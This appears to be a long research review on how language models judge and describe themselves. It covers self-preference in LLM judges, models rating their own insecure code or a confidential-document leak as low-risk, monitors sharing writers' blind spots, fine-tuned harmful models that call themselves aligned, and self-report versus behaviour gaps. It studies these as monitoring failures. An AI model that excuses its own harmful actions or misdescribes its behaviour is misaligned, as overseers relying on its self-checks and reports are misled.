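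A model's preference for its own replies can be overstated if its general leniency as a judge isn't subtracted. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 3,000 replies in mental-health, companion and coaching conversations, then had each model rate all of them. On a five-point scale, Gemini rated its own replies 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. Keeman and Keeman treat this gap as self-preference, but their averages imply that Gemini also rated the other models' replies about 0.56 points higher than the other judges did, which leaves about 0.4 points specific to its own.

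The same adjustment changes the result for Claude. It rated its own replies 0.12 points lower than the other judges did, which Keeman and Keeman describe as mild self-criticism. But it rated the other replies about 0.9 points lower than those judges did, so it was easier on itself than on the others. The gap may also be smaller for Claude's own replies because they were good enough for all three judges to rate them highly.

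*MHSafeEval* (2026) reports no sign of self-preference when GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged counselling replies. The two judges agreed on 60% of replies from GPT-3.5 and 62% of those from Gemini 2.5. These similar rates are weak evidence against self-preference, because they could also arise if each judge favoured its own family and the two disagreed about both sets of replies. More worryingly, the judges agreed only 46% to 57% of the time on whether a reply was harmful for five of the eight models that wrote the replies.

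When a model judges its own answers leniently, none of these comparisons can show whether it favours them because they are its own or misses the same problems it missed when writing them.

### The same action, judged in different places

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, separated these explanations by keeping the action the same and changing where it appeared. In the baseline, the action, such as a piece of code, appeared in the user's message in a new conversation. In the other conditions, it appeared in the model's own turn, and the model rated it in the same response or the next one. Differences in the action's quality or style therefore could not explain a change in its rating.

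In one experiment, GPT-5 wrote fixes for software bugs, and the projects' own tests showed which ones worked. GPT-5's ratings of its fixes separated working from failing ones with an AUROC of 0.99 when it rated them in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next turn, and 0.89 in the same response. Given one working and one failing fix, it therefore ranked them in the wrong order about 1% of the time in a new conversation and 11% of the time in the same response. Compared with its ratings in a new conversation, its ratings in the original conversation rose most for the fixes that failed.

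GPT-5 recognised the faults when it saw the same code in a new conversation, so a shared blind spot can't explain this drop. The new position wasn't enough to cause it either, because Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC stayed at 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's fixes as if it had written them. Across pairs of models, the effect was usually strongest when a model rated its own work.

Telling the model who wrote the code made little difference to its ratings. Khullar and colleagues labelled the same insecure code as the model's own, labelled it as another model's, or left it unlabelled, and the average ratings usually stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale. A developer who tests for this bias by adding "you wrote this" to a prompt would probably miss it.

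The safety results point the same way but are less complete. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code when they judged it as their own earlier work. All the code in that test was insecure, so the models may have become more willing to approve any code without getting worse at telling secure code from insecure code. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before rating code did not consistently reduce the bias.

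The bias was less consistent for essays that the models had not written. When Khullar and colleagues presented such essays as a model's own work, seven of the ten models gave harsher harm ratings, with changes ranging from 0.74 points more lenient to 2.42 points harsher. This fits the finding that the effect depends largely on whether the model actually wrote what it is judging.

Khullar and colleagues suggest that models somehow recognise their own work, but they did not identify how. Direct tests of self-recognition give mixed results. *Know Thyself?* (2025) found that models were poor at identifying their own text and tended to attribute text to the GPT or Claude families, even when given a list of possible authors. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) found that stronger models recognised their own answers more often and were more likely to favour those answers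 when they were wrong. Superficial changes to the wording affected both recognition and favouritism.

A model might also favour its own text without recognising it as its own, because the wording is predictable to it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests for this by recording the probability the judge assigns to each answer.

### When writer and judge miss the same harm

Moving an output to a new conversation is an easy way to avoid the bias that Khullar and colleagues found. It would not help with a shared blind spot, because the model would still fail to recognise the harm.

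Suppose a model is about to give 1,000 harmful answers. In 900 the harm is obvious, such as a threat, and the model recognises it 95% of the time. In the other 100 the harm is subtle, such as dangerous financial advice, and the model recognises it 10% of the time. The model withholds every answer it recognises as harmful and passes the rest to a judge. One possible judge recognises each kind of harm at the same rate as the model. Another is unrelated to the model and recognises 86.5% of each kind. If given all 1,000 answers, either judge would catch 86.5% of them.

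| | Obvious harms | Subtle harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers before any check | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Answers the writer passes on | 45 | 90 | 135 |
| Missed by a judge with the same blind spot | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Missed by an unrelated judge | 6 | 12 | 18 |

The judge with the same blind spot as the writer catches only 38% of the harmful answers that reach it, and nearly all of its misses are subtle harms. A test on the original 1,000 answers would not reveal the problem, because both judges would get the same score. Researchers need to test a judge on the harmful outputs that the writer failed to recognise, using labels from a source that does not share the blind spot.

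Adding more judges may help less than expected. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine judges on a labelling task unrelated to safety. Their errors overlapped so much that they were worth only about two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1% of the total), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

Averaging judges' scores can also hide a problem that only one judge flags. In Keeman and Keeman's study, Claude flagged 30.8% of the replies to people in crisis as failures, while Gemini flagged 9.7%. A single psychologist's ratings suggested that Gemini was much too lenient on these replies, and the averaged scores retained some of that leniency. For harms like these, a developer could send an output to a person whenever any judge flags it. This would produce more false alarms and would still miss any harm that no judge flags.

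## Models fine-tuned to be harmful, then asked about themselves

A developer who has just fine-tuned a model may care more about whether the training changed its general behavior than about any single answer. To test whether a model can report such a change, researchers cause one by fine-tuning it on bad examples. They then ask the model about itself and compare its answers with its behavior.

### Habits that the training never named

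In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways without describing the behavior to them. One model learned from examples of choices between options such as a guaranteed reward and a 50% chance of a larger one. The right answer was always the gamble, but the examples never labeled it risky. When the researchers later asked the model about its attitude to risk, it could describe itself as risk-seeking. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives another example from the same work, in which a model trained on insecure code could state, "The code I write is insecure."

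Another habit came from a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get the other player to say a secret word without saying it first or revealing its aim. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated all three experiments on open models, with questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The models' answers matched their training 100% of the time for risk, 82% for insecure code and about 70% for the secret words.

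A model could give these answers without observing its own behaviour. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined how training on gambles changes the activations of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model. The training mostly added a steering vector, a fixed pattern whose direction was nearly the same whether the model was reading a training example or a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. In a model trained to play safe, the words most closely associated with this vector included "cautious" and "lowering". Wang and colleagues got the same self-descriptions when they trained only a steering vector, without fine-tuning the model. A steering vector associated with risk could make a model choose gambles and also make it more likely to call itself risky.

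The effects of these vectors seem to be specific to each habit. When Bozoukov and colleagues added vectors learned from gambles to a model and asked about its code, only 18% to 22% of its answers called the code insecure, compared with 76% to 87% with vectors learned from insecure code. So training on one bad habit does not simply make a model agree with any criticism of itself. But separate vectors for separate habits are not evidence of a general ability to observe itself, either.

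A model can fail to report a behavior that depends on a trigger. Wang and colleagues trained a model to gamble only when its instructions contained a trigger. It followed this rule almost perfectly on new examples, but it was worse than the original model at reporting that it had such a rule. Betley, Bao and colleagues had more success with the same test, so the result may depend on the model. A developer who relied on asking the model could miss harm that appears only under particular conditions.

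### Making GPT-4.1 harmful, then repairing it

"Risky" and "insecure" directly describe the training examples in those experiments. Vaugrante and colleagues instead asked models whether they were harmful in general, which the examples did not show. They misaligned GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano, with either 800 wrongly answered trivia questions or the 6,000 insecure coding tasks. They then realigned each model with correct answers to the same questions or with secure code.

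Each cell in the table gives measured harm, then self-rated harm, both on a 0 to 1 scale. Measured harm is the judge's score for the worst of ten answers to each prompt, and self-rated harm is the average over the four ways of asking.

| | GPT-4.1 | mini | nano | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.07 / 0.00 | 0.08 / 0.00 | 0.07 / 0.06 | 0.07 / 0.02 |
| Misaligned with wrong trivia | 0.80 / 0.64 | 0.60 / 0.59 | 0.73 / 0.63 | 0.71 / 0.62 |
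| Realigned with correct trivia | 0.18 / 0.00 | 0.52 / 0.26 | 0.60 / 0.17 | 0.43 / 0.14 |
| Misaligned with insecure code | 0.41 / 0.59 | 0.56 / 0.24 | 0.21 / 0.27 | 0.39 / 0.36 |
| Realigned with secure code | 0.17 / 0.08 | 0.32 / 0.31 | 0.23 / 0.31 | 0.24 / 0.23 |

The code models' average harm score (0.39) and average self-rating (0.36) are close, which doesn't show that they are well calibrated because the two scales have no common unit. The harm score describes how severe the worst answers were, while the self-rating combines choices between two words with positions on a scale. A better test is whether the more harmful models gave themselves higher ratings (resolution across models). Vaugrante and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.79 between harm scores and self-ratings across the 15 versions.

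Much of that correlation comes from the extremes. It falls to about 0.66 without the three original models, which were all harmless and rated themselves at or near zero, and to about 0.2 when the three models misaligned by trivia are also removed. Removing extreme cases lowers most correlations, and the nine remaining models are too few for a reliable estimate. But those nine had been partly repaired or were less severely misaligned, and a developer would most need help ranking models like these. The 15 versions are also not independent, because they all descend from the same three models.

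The realigned trivia models are the most worrying case. On average, their self-ratings went 80% of the way back to the original level, but their harm scores went only 44% of the way. The nano model's harm score fell only from 0.73 to 0.60, while its self-rating fell from 0.63 to 0.17. A developer who ranked models by self-rating would think this model safer than the nano model trained on insecure code, which had a higher self-rating (0.27) but a much lower harm score (0.21).

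Scoring only the worst answer may account for part of this gap. Suppose realignment cuts the chance of a harmful answer from 50% to 10% on every prompt. Harmful answers would then be 80% rarer, so a self-rating that fell by 80% would be accurate. But the chance that at least one of ten answers is harmful would fall only from 99.9% to 65%. Averaging the ten answers, which Vaugrante and colleagues had already collected, would show whether the realigned models misjudged themselves or correctly described their typical behaviour.

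Averaged across the three code models, harm fell from 0.39 to 0.24 after realignment, and self-ratings fell from 0.36 to 0.23. The fall in self-ratings came entirely from the full-size GPT-4.1, which went from 0.59 to 0.08. Mini's self-rating rose from 0.24 to 0.31 even though it had become much less harmful, and nano's rose slightly too. Before realignment, mini was the most harmful of the three and gave itself the lowest rating.

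Vaugrante and colleagues also asked the models what they would do in hypothetical situations, such as when their actions might cause harm as a side effect. The share of harmful choices had a rank correlation of 0.90 with measured harm. This was higher than the correlation for the self-ratings, but with 15 model versions the difference could be due to chance. The choices also didn't reveal the problem with the realigned trivia models, which picked the harmful option only 9% of the time.

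### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

Models fine-tuned on trivia and on code differed in how harmful they became and how much they criticized themselves, so the result might depend on the subject of the harmful training. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested this by fine-tuning copies of an open model, Qwen 2.5 32B, on six kinds of bad data: risky financial advice, extreme sports advice, bad medical advice, insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice.

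Each model was given 150 pairs of descriptions of AI systems and asked which system in each pair it more closely resembled. The aligned system might challenge stereotypes and decline dangerous requests, while the misaligned one might call gender equality unnecessary. The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice chose the misaligned system 96% to 100% of the time. The models trained on code, security and legal data chose the aligned system every time.

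The three models that called themselves aligned were not consistently less harmful than the three that called themselves misaligned. Each model answered 350 questions ten times, and only its worst answer to each question counted. The models that called themselves misaligned gave harmful answers to 87% to 93% of the questions. Among those that called themselves aligned, the rate was 65% for the model trained on code, 97% for security and 92% for legal data. The security model was the most harmful of the six by this measure, but it never chose the misaligned description.

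Weckauff and colleagues call a model that behaves harmfully a coherent persona if it identifies with the misaligned system, and an inverted persona if it identifies with the aligned one. If a developer had tested for safety by asking the models which system they identified with, half of the harmful ones would have passed.

The models might have been reacting to the wording of the descriptions instead of comparing the systems with themselves. Each Qwen model also came from a single training run, so chance could have affected which group it fell into. A partial repeat with Llama 3.1 70B makes both explanations less likely, because the same three kinds of data produced models that called themselves misaligned. The table includes a test where the model had to pick out its own answers.

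| Llama 3.1 70B trained on | Chose the misaligned description | Picked its own harmful answers | Picked its own harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 95% | 90% | 59% |
| Extreme sports advice | 81% | 81% | 59% |
| Bad medical advice | 76% | 67% | 57% |
| Insecure code | 1% | 25% | 88% |
| Bad security advice | 10% | 30% | 71% |
| Bad legal advice | 14% | 41% | 65% |

The split is less sharp than in Qwen, and for the first three models the last column is based on only six to eight answers per model. The Llama models trained on code, security and legal data were less harmful than their Qwen counterparts but rated themselves as more misaligned.

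### Recognising and rating their own answers

To test output recognition, Weckauff and colleagues showed each model a question with two answers and asked which one it would be more likely to give. One was the model's own answer. The original Qwen wrote the other to be the opposite of that answer, so each pair had one harmful answer and one harmless one.

The Qwen models trained on financial, sports and medical advice picked their own harmful answers 99%, 93% and 88% of the time, but they picked their own harmless answers no more often than chance. The model trained on insecure code picked 97% of its harmless answers and only 14% of its harmful ones.

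These choices depended more on whether the text was harmful than on who wrote it. The insecure-code model picked the harmless text 97% of the time when it had written that text itself, and 86% of the time when the original Qwen had written it. The test therefore mostly measured what kind of answer a model attributes to itself, so the high scores for financial advice do not show that the model recognised its own writing.

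Weckauff and colleagues also asked the models to predict the harm score, from 1 to 5, that a judge would give their answers. In the blind condition, the model made its prediction before answering. In the shown condition, it could read its answer first. In both conditions, all the models guessed too high for their harmless answers and too low for their harmful ones.

This pattern is hard to interpret. A model that knew nothing about its answers would produce it by guessing 3 every time. A model with useful but noisy information would also produce it, through regression to the mean. In the blind condition, even a well-informed model would show it, because its answers can vary. If its answers to a question score 1 half the time and 5 half the time, its best average prediction is 3, which is always wrong by two points. Variable answers cannot explain the errors in the shown condition, where seeing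 the answer improved the predictions only modestly. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to check how well the predictions rank the answers by harm.

The models made the same kind of errors when they rated one another's answers. The model trained on financial advice typically rated other models' completely harmless answers about two points too high. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had trouble judging how harmful a text was, whoever wrote it. The models that called themselves aligned were no worse at predicting their scores than those that called themselves misaligned, so the groups differ in how they describe themselves, not in how they score an answer.

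### Forced choices and graded ratings

In both studies, fine-tuned models rated themselves as more harmful than the original models did on the same four-part self-rating. On its scale from aligned to misaligned, Vaugrante and colleagues' three GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code averaged 0.40, compared with 0.05 before training. Weckauff and colleagues' three models with inverted personas rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. The studies seem to disagree about insecure code on a different measure, in which Weckauff and colleagues' model chose a description of itself and picked the aligned one every time.

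A forced choice may hide a change that a graded rating would show. Suppose a model's view of itself moves from 0.04 to 0.35, on a scale where 0 is aligned and 1 is misaligned. If the model answers "misaligned" only above 0.5, it will answer "aligned" both before and after, and the question will not detect the change. A model that moves to 0.65 will then answer "misaligned" every time, so the same question will exaggerate its change and make the two models look like opposites, even though their views of themselves differ only moderately.

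This would also explain an apparently contradictory result from Vaugrante and colleagues. Their trivia models looked most misaligned when they had to choose between two words and least misaligned when they gave a number. A forced choice would exaggerate the change in the trivia models if they were above the threshold, and hide the change in the inverted personas if they were below it.

Weckauff and colleagues' counting method could add to this effect. They showed each pair of descriptions ten times and used the majority choice, so a model that chose the misaligned description three times would count as having chosen the aligned one.

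However, the ratings of 0.28 to 0.41 are only partly graded, because they average two graded formats with two forced choices, one between words and one between languages. Publishing each model's results for the four formats separately would show whether the graded formats detect a change that the forced choices miss.

The higher ratings might also be noise. A model that answered at random would average about 0.5, so if training made its answers less reliable, its self-rating would rise from near zero even if it had learned nothing about itself. A model that answered at random 70% of the time and otherwise called itself aligned would average 0.35. Vaugrante and colleagues report that their code models often gave random or irrelevant responses, such as pieces of code. The researchers scored ambiguous choices as 0.5. Noise could also explain why mini and nano still rated themselves 0.31 after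 training on secure code. It cannot explain the misaligned trivia models' ratings, which averaged 0.67 across six traits. Researchers could measure the noise by fine-tuning a model on equally unusual but harmless data and checking how much its self-rating rises.

The output-recognition result is harder to reconcile with a hidden signal. If the insecure-code model had some information about its harmfulness, but too little to call itself misaligned, seeing one of its own harmful answers should have helped it recognize the answer as its own. But it picked those answers only 14% of the time, far less often than it would have by guessing. Because it was choosing between a harmful and a harmless text, a strong preference for the harmless one could have outweighed a weak signal, but any such signal was too weak to be useful to someone checking the model.

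The model may also have had a good reason to reject those answers. It was asked which answer it would be *more likely* to give, and every model gave harmful answers less often on a single try than the worst-of-ten figures suggest. A model that answers a question harmfully one time in ten is right to say that the harmless answer is more typical. But this does not explain why the two groups differed, since the security and legal models were about as harmful by the worst-of-ten measure as the three that claimed their harmful answers.

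### Answering in character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of why a model trained on bad financial advice would call itself misaligned, and the explanation doesn't require introspection. A language model learns to simulate many characters as it learns to predict human writing. Its developers then train it to play one of them, a helpful assistant. Further fine-tuning acts as evidence about what this assistant is like. If the assistant keeps giving dangerous advice, the model becomes more likely to portray it as malicious, and a malicious character behaves badly in other situations too.

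On this account, a self-rating is something the character says. An author can write a crook's confession without examining their own mind. In the same way, a model can rate itself as harmful because that fits the character, without drawing on information about its behaviour or activations. The rating will be accurate if the character both does harm and admits it.

There is good evidence that characters play some part in emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that could steer the model towards misalignment. In ordinary documents, the pattern was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Marks and colleagues also point out that insecure code does not make a model broadly misaligned if the user in each training example explicitly asks for it. The code is much the same, but writing it on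 request does not suggest malice.

The persona account has more trouble explaining models that do harm and call themselves aligned. A harmful character might confess or lie, so the account fits either answer but does not predict which one a given dataset will produce. The model trained on bad medical advice called itself misaligned, even though that advice looks like ordinary advice. Training on hidden harm, such as concealed flaws in code, therefore does not by itself explain why a model calls itself aligned. Weckauff and colleagues do not know which features of the data determine the answer. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

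Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some training strengthens the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those behind self-description. They looked for signs of this by comparing two directions in each model's activations. One was the average difference between harmful and harmless answers, and the other was the average difference between self-ratings as misaligned and as aligned. The two directions were nearly at right angles, so moving along one barely changes the position along the other.

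This is consistent with harm and self-description being separate. It does not explain the inverted personas, because the two directions were nearly at right angles in all six models, including those whose self-descriptions matched their behaviour. The result could also come from comparing different kinds of text. The harm direction came from full answers to questions, while the self-rating direction came mostly from one-word or one-number replies, so the self-rating direction may partly reflect which word the model wrote. Unrelated directions in a large network are usually nearly at right angles anyway.

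Another experiment gives more direct evidence that self-ratings can change without a change in behaviour. Weckauff and colleagues first trained some models on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, then fine-tuned them to be harmful. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models that skipped the first step, but were about equally harmful. A developer could wrongly take the higher self-ratings to mean that the models were more dangerous.

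Other researchers doubt that harmful training produces a stable bad character. Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times each. Most of the models often failed to name themselves or their developer correctly and gave many different accounts of themselves. The models also had to identify which of two news summaries they had written and which Claude had written. In all but one case, harmful training reduced their accuracy to about chance.

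Tagade and colleagues therefore describe emergent misalignment as the breakdown of the model's original character, not the adoption of an evil one. Their models included Qwen 2.5 32B trained on risky financial advice and on bad medical advice. Weckauff and colleagues found coherent personas with the same model and kinds of data. The two results are compatible, because choosing between two ready-made descriptions is easier for a model than describing itself consistently. But calling the personas "coherent" may suggest more stability than these models have.

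Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, gave questionnaires to models playing a range of characters. Across four model families, harmful fine-tuning made their answers more extreme, and less consistent across repeats of the same question. Costa and Vicente suggest that the training damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. If this damage also affects how a model describes its usual assistant character, a single self-rating would be unreliable, and a forced choice would be a particularly poor way to measure small changes.

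A misaligned model's descriptions of itself may also make other models misaligned if they are used as training data. Tagade and colleagues trained the original GPT-4.1 on self-descriptions from a misaligned GPT-4.1. The new model became at least as misaligned as the model that wrote them, whereas training on the original model's self-descriptions had no similar effect. Developers who collect self-assessments from a harmful model should therefore be careful about reusing them as training data.

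Training on insecure code was again an exception. GPT-4.1 still usually identified itself correctly afterwards, but it could no longer reliably recognise its own summaries. Vaugrante and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code rated its harmfulness at 0.59, so a model can correctly give its name and developer even when its description of its character has changed greatly. The signs of an unstable identity appeared when Tagade and colleagues told the model to answer as a Python string, which resembles its training data. A developer who fine-tunes a model on code should therefore ask about its character in code as well as in prose.

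## Questionnaire answers compared with behaviour

Most models in use have not been through harmful training like this, so the differences between them are subtler. Researchers use a method from personality psychology to test whether these models describe themselves correctly. They give a model a questionnaire about a trait and a task that measures the same trait in its behaviour, then check whether the two scores correlate.

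Researchers can compare questionnaire answers with behaviour across models, using one questionnaire score and one behaviour score for each. They can also make the comparison within one model, to see whether its answers change along with its behaviour across runs with different settings.

### Broad traits

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 chat models a questionnaire on self-control and one on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The models then did tasks adapted from experiments on people. To measure sycophancy, the researchers had a model answer a moral dilemma, showed it a user's opposing opinion and asked again. To measure risk-taking, they had it choose how many of 32 cards to turn over, where some cards earned points and others lost them.

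Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

This test partly measures whether models resemble people, rather than whether they describe themselves correctly. Agreeable people tend to conform, so a model that calls itself agreeable but keeps its opinion on a moral dilemma counts as a failure. Its description could still be correct if it is agreeable in the sense of being polite.

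Another experiment by Han and colleagues relies less on human patterns. When told to play an agreeable character, models rated themselves as much more agreeable, but their sycophancy changed little and inconsistently. A developer who used such a prompt and checked the result only with a questionnaire would think it had worked.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Human traits may be the wrong terms for describing software. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times, and Contreras grouped the answers into five traits. To measure behaviour, Contreras collected 2,500 replies to ordinary user prompts. Three judge models rated all the replies, and 151 people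 rated a sample of 300.

The models answered consistently, but their answers barely correlated with how people rated their replies: the correlation across models averaged 0.09 over the five traits. Only self-rated verbosity was close to useful, with a correlation of 0.40, and that could be due to chance.

The trait closest to harm is guardedness, which covers general caution and refusing ambiguous requests. People's ratings of guardedness were the most reliable of the five traits, so the models differed noticeably in how guarded they were. Yet the models' self-ratings correlated at −0.14 with people's ratings (95% confidence interval −0.49 to 0.16). Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

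Contreras's result seems to conflict with Gondil's finding that models predict their own refusals well. Gondil asked about particular requests and compared requests within each model, whereas Contreras used general statements such as "I tend to" and compared models with one another. The difference in results therefore doesn't show that specific questions work better. A model may correctly predict that it will refuse to explain bomb-making and still misjudge whether it refuses more often than other models.

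Contreras also found a problem with using judge models as the standard. Models' self-ratings of responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request) correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Differences in length and formatting did not explain this. The gap between the two correlations was only just significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras did not correct for multiple comparisons. If the gap is real, relying on judge models could make self-ratings look accurate when people reading the same replies would disagree with them.

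### Asking about a specific act

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* tested whether more specific questions predict behaviour better, using 11 models including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. Alongside the Big Five, the researchers used questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions towards a particular act predict it better than their general character does. For example, they might pair a Big Five question about whether the model sees itself as cautious with one about whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, while the correlation for broad traits rarely exceeds 0.20.

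The table gives the average within-model correlation between answers to the specific questions and behaviour, first with both in the same conversation and then with each in a separate one. The last column shows whether behaviour stayed the same between the two set-ups.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (stating confidence accurately) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
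| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The honesty figures are for the model's attitude towards stating its confidence accurately, and the others are for its intentions. Even in a shared conversation, no Big Five trait did better than 0.07 on honesty, sycophancy or risk-taking, so specific questions clearly helped there.

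In separate conversations, most of the agreement on honesty remained, but the agreement on sycophancy disappeared. Of the 11 models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still had a reliably positive correlation across the tasks. Haiku's fell from 0.75 to 0.65 and Llama's rose from 0.38 to 0.66, while Qwen3 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14. A developer who tested only within one conversation would have ranked Qwen second of the 11 for self-knowledge.

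The researchers also gave the models detailed characters to play, to see whether a model needs a stable identity before its answers can match its actions. The characters mostly made the self-descriptions more consistent between conversations, but none of the nine models that had failed the test passed it while playing a character.

### How a shared conversation creates agreement

A language model writes each reply based on everything already in the conversation, including its own earlier answers. If a model has just agreed that it intends to defer to others when unsure, and a user then disagrees with it, the natural continuation is for the model to give way. Its answer and behaviour would match even if it had picked the answer at random and had no tendency to defer in other conversations.

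The wording of the questions can have the same effect. In the sycophancy task, half of the questionnaires asked about deferring when uncertain and half about relying on independent judgment. Models tended to adopt whichever policy the questionnaire described, without being instructed to.

Both explanations fit the results for sycophancy. The models described their sycophancy fairly similarly in the two set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), but their actual sycophancy in one was unrelated to their sycophancy in the other. So moving the questionnaire changed behaviour much more than self-description. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could insert a questionnaire answer that the model did not give and see whether its behaviour matches that answer.

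If stating an intention makes a model keep to it, asking about its intentions could help control it, but would be a poor way to monitor it, because most users never ask this before they ask for help. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* warns that auditing a model in a single conversation could underestimate sycophancy and lead to misleading safety certificates.

The negative correlations for implicit bias need a different explanation. This task measures whether a model links social groups with stereotyped words. The researchers suggest that the models resemble people who show more bias when they try hard to suppress it. The scoring could also explain the correlations more simply. As with sycophancy, there were two questionnaires, one about sorting words without bias and one about sorting them quickly and intuitively. The researchers reversed the behaviour score where necessary, so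 that a high score meant acting as that questionnaire described. If a model shows the same bias every time but always endorses unbiased sorting more strongly, its behaviour fits the policy it endorses less. This produces a strong negative correlation even though the model's behaviour never varied. Under either explanation, the models' stated intention to be unbiased was misleading about how they behaved.

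### Steering the answer and the action together

Using separate conversations removes the effect of consistency, but a questionnaire and a card game are very different texts, and a model may be in a different state when it reads each one. To address this, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, added the same steering vector to a model's activations, at the same strength, in both conversations. If a single tendency produces both the model's answers and its behaviour, a vector that strengthens that tendency should change both.

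They built vectors in nine ways, which fall into the four families in the table. Most were the average difference in activations between two contrasting conditions, such as reading a description of a bold person and reading one of a cautious person. They tested the vectors on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured behaviour with the card game and a similar game in which each pump of a balloon earns more but may burst it. The questionnaires were a Big Five inventory and one about risky activities.

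| Source of the vectors | Effect on behaviour | Effect on questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the game | 6.2 | 33.4 (risky activities), 6.9 (Big Five) |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles typical of risk-takers | 0.4 | 8.9 |

The figures are medians, measured in standard deviations of the effects of random vectors. The researchers counted an effect only if it was above 3.5. These units show how far each effect exceeds chance, but effect sizes cannot be compared between the two columns, because random vectors may move one measure more than the other.

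Vectors built from descriptions and personality profiles changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and behaviour in none. Vectors built from the model's own choices did nearly the opposite. Applying the vectors more strongly did not make either kind reliably change both answers and behaviour.

An instruction such as "Flip as many cards as possible" also encourages a model to choose large numbers, which could explain why the vectors built from instructions seemed to be an exception. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the parts of the vectors that carried cues like this, the instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour, which was indistinguishable from the effect of random vectors. The vectors built from the model's own choices kept 74%.

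Even those vectors did not capture a general tendency to take risks. A vector built from choices in one game had only 7% as much effect in the other game. If a model has no general level of risk-taking, a question about that level has no correct answer, however accurate the model's self-knowledge is.

The researchers also combined a vector that changed behaviour with one that changed self-description, and behaviour and self-description shifted in the same direction in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-description vector, the two shifted in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A model in that state can describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks. This method requires access to the model's activations, so the result shows that such a state is possible but not that ordinary training produces it.

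Weckauff and colleagues also found nearly unrelated directions for harmful behaviour and self-description, but the evidence on risk-taking is stronger because it includes interventions. Vectors for one measure kept 92% to 102% of their effect after the researchers removed everything these vectors shared with the other measure's vectors.

Still, this separation between self-description and behaviour may not be general. Wang and colleagues trained a single steering vector that made a model both choose gambles and describe itself as risk-seeking. Most of the vectors in the newer study are simple averages, and averaging may miss a direction that changes both. The correlation for risk-taking was also weak to begin with, at only 0.22 in a shared conversation. Nobody seems to have repeated the steering experiment on honesty, where questionnaire answers and behaviour still agreed when measured in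 separate conversations.

### Models that misjudge their version and abilities

It would seem easier for a model to know which model it is than to know its own tendencies. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models which model they thought they were, with no system prompt to tell them. The models correctly named their family, such as Claude, but not their tier (Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) or version. *Know Thyself?* reported much the same for earlier models.

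The models also misjudged their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 expected similar scores on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch. Recent models mostly underestimated themselves. Variengien then gave them web access and tools for running code so they could test themselves, but their estimates barely changed. Most of the small change came from models that worked out when their training data ended and inferred that they must be a later release.

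Variengien suggests that a model's picture of itself comes more from what its training text says about earlier AI systems than from its own experience in training. *Some models don't identify with their official name* offers a similar explanation, that early chat models often called themselves ChatGPT because their training text contained few other examples of an AI assistant. If this is right, a model's self-description will tend to lag behind its abilities when they improve quickly.

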